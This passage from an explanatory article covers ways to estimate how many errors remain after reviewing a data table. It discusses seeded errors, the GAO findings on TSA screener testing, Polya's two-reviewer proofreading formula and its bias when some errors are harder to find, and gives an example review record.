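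The rate can still be useful for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who find more of the seeded threats also do better in a certification test. An analyst could use the same seeded errors to compare two ways of reviewing a table, even if both detection rates are too high.

Reviewers may also recognise a test by the person running it. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests airport screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015, an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was difficult to find testers the screeners wouldn't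 recognise.

GAO also found gaps in the records of the seeded X-ray images. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in 2013, so the auditors refused to use the data to describe national trends. GAO recommended complete reporting and has since closed that recommendation as implemented.

Seeding also changes the review it is supposed to measure. People find more errors when errors are common, so a reviewer may do better on a table with 20 extra errors than on an ordinary one. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, extra displays with targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68% to 76%. In another, the extra displays gave no benefit for a letter that never appeared in them.

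Whoever plants the errors has to remove them afterwards. In the example, the analyst missed 14 of the 20 planted errors, and the table had fewer than 14 real ones. Leaving those 14 in would cost $2,800, at $200 each. Cameron cites a software engineering guide's warning that testers can leave planted faults in a program by mistake. It is safest to plant the errors in a copy, keep a list of the original values, and transfer only the corrections of real errors to the original table.

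### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any. The mathematician George Polya described the method in a one-page note. In Polya (1976), *Probabilities in Proofreading*, two people read the same proofs without consulting each other. One finds a misprints, the other finds b, and c of these are the same. The estimated total is

a·b/c

and the estimated number that both missed is

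(a − c)·(b − c)/c

Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* explains the formula in terms of detection rates. The first reader found c of the b misprints the second reader found, so the first reader's detection rate is about c/b. Dividing a, the number of misprints the first reader found, by this rate gives an estimate of the total. The misprints the second reader found are used in the same way as seeded errors, except that they are real.

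Polya wasn't the first to use this estimate. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial that traces it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and adds that demographers use it to estimate vital events, such as births and deaths. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

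Suppose the analyst finds six plausible errors, a colleague finds five, and three are the same. The estimated total is 6 × 5/3, or ten. Together they have found eight, so two remain. A small change in the overlap changes the result considerably. If only two were the same, the estimated total would be 15, with six remaining.

If the two reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. This will happen often when both only read the output. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding each of the ten plausible errors, the chance of no overlap is 0.96^10, or about two in three.

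The reviewers also have to check the same cells separately. If they discuss what they find, the overlap grows and the estimate of the remaining errors becomes too low. The estimate becomes too high if one concentrates on the first half of the table and the other on the second, because they then find fewer of the same errors.

### When some errors are much easier to see

Even two independent reviewers will underestimate how many errors remain if some are much harder to find than others. Suppose an output has 20 visible errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 plausible ones, which each finds 10% of the time. The table below shows the average results.

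| | Visible errors | Plausible errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the table | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 20 | 24.4 |
| Estimated number left | 0.2 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Actual number left | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

The estimate in the last column is about one remaining error, although 16 actually remain. The reviewers seem to agree closely, but almost all of their overlap comes from the visible errors, so the formula gives a detection rate of 82% for all errors.

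*Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from the volunteer book-proofreading project Distributed Proofreaders, warns of this bias in Polya's formula. Tierney's *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (1983) showed that repeated reading causes a similar problem, because each reading removes mostly easy errors and the next one finds a smaller share of what is left. In the example above, about 13 of the 40 errors would remain after four readings, nearly all of them plausible. Applying the average detection rate of 50% to every reading would give an estimate of only 2.5.

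In Tierney's most extreme case, the average detection rate is 90%, and after four readings 22 times as many errors remain as a constant rate would predict. His table gives the standard deviation of the detection rates as 0.05, but the other parameters in the same row imply about 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the factor would be about three. The printed value looks plausible, so a reader can find the mistake only by recalculating the standard deviation from the other parameters.

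Tierney recommends grouping errors that are about equally easy to find and counting each group separately. In the example, this gives the right answer on average for both groups. But the two reviewers would both find the same plausible error only 0.2 times on average, so about 82% of the time they would have no plausible errors in common and couldn't estimate the total for that group. They would at least know that they can't use the visible errors to estimate it.

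More complex formulas allow for some errors being easier to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the formulas into four types, depending on whether they let detection rates vary between errors, between reviewers, both or neither. The more complex methods usually need more people. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. An analyst with one colleague will usually learn more about plausible errors from a random sample or realistic seeds.

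### What a review record should state

To let others judge the review of a table, the record should state what the reviewer compared with what, how many values were checked, who checked them, and the estimated detection rate for each kind of error. A note that somebody "reviewed and approved" the table isn't enough. The invented record below is for the analyst's table, where a colleague planted ten swapped digits and ten misplaced values among the cells to be checked.

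| Kind of error | Comparison | Cells checked | Checked by | Real errors found | Seeds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or garbled cell | Each cell with the expected number format | 2,000 | Spreadsheet | 60 | No seeds |
| Digit transposition | Digits with the annual report | 480, chosen at random | Analyst | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Misplaced value | Row and column labels with the annual report | 480, the same cells | Analyst | 1 | 7 of 10 |
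| Wrong scale | None | 0 | Nobody | Unknown | No seeds |

In this record, the 90% detection rate for swapped digits applies to only 24% of the table, so the review would find about 22% of the swapped digits in the whole table. It would find about 17% of the misplaced values. The review found one error of each type, and dividing by these rates gives about five swapped digits and six misplaced values in total, so roughly nine errors remain. The estimate is very rough because there are so few errors and seeds, and the record should include the counts as well as the percentages so that readers can see this.

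The record should also explain how the reviewer chose the cells. If the analyst had picked the 480 most important cells instead of a random sample, those cells would be safer to use, but the result couldn't be applied to the other 1,520. The reader also needs to know which versions of the table and model the record covers, and whether the reviewer saw the extracted value before opening the source.

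If two people reviewed the table, the record should keep separate lists of the errors each person found, because a merged list doesn't show which errors both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) presents methods for cases where only each inspector's total is available, but explains that knowing which defects both inspectors found should give more precise estimates.

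The last row of the record may be the most useful to a lender. It shows that nobody has checked whether the sales figures are in thousands or millions, so the lender can look up the scale in a company's report before deciding on a loan.
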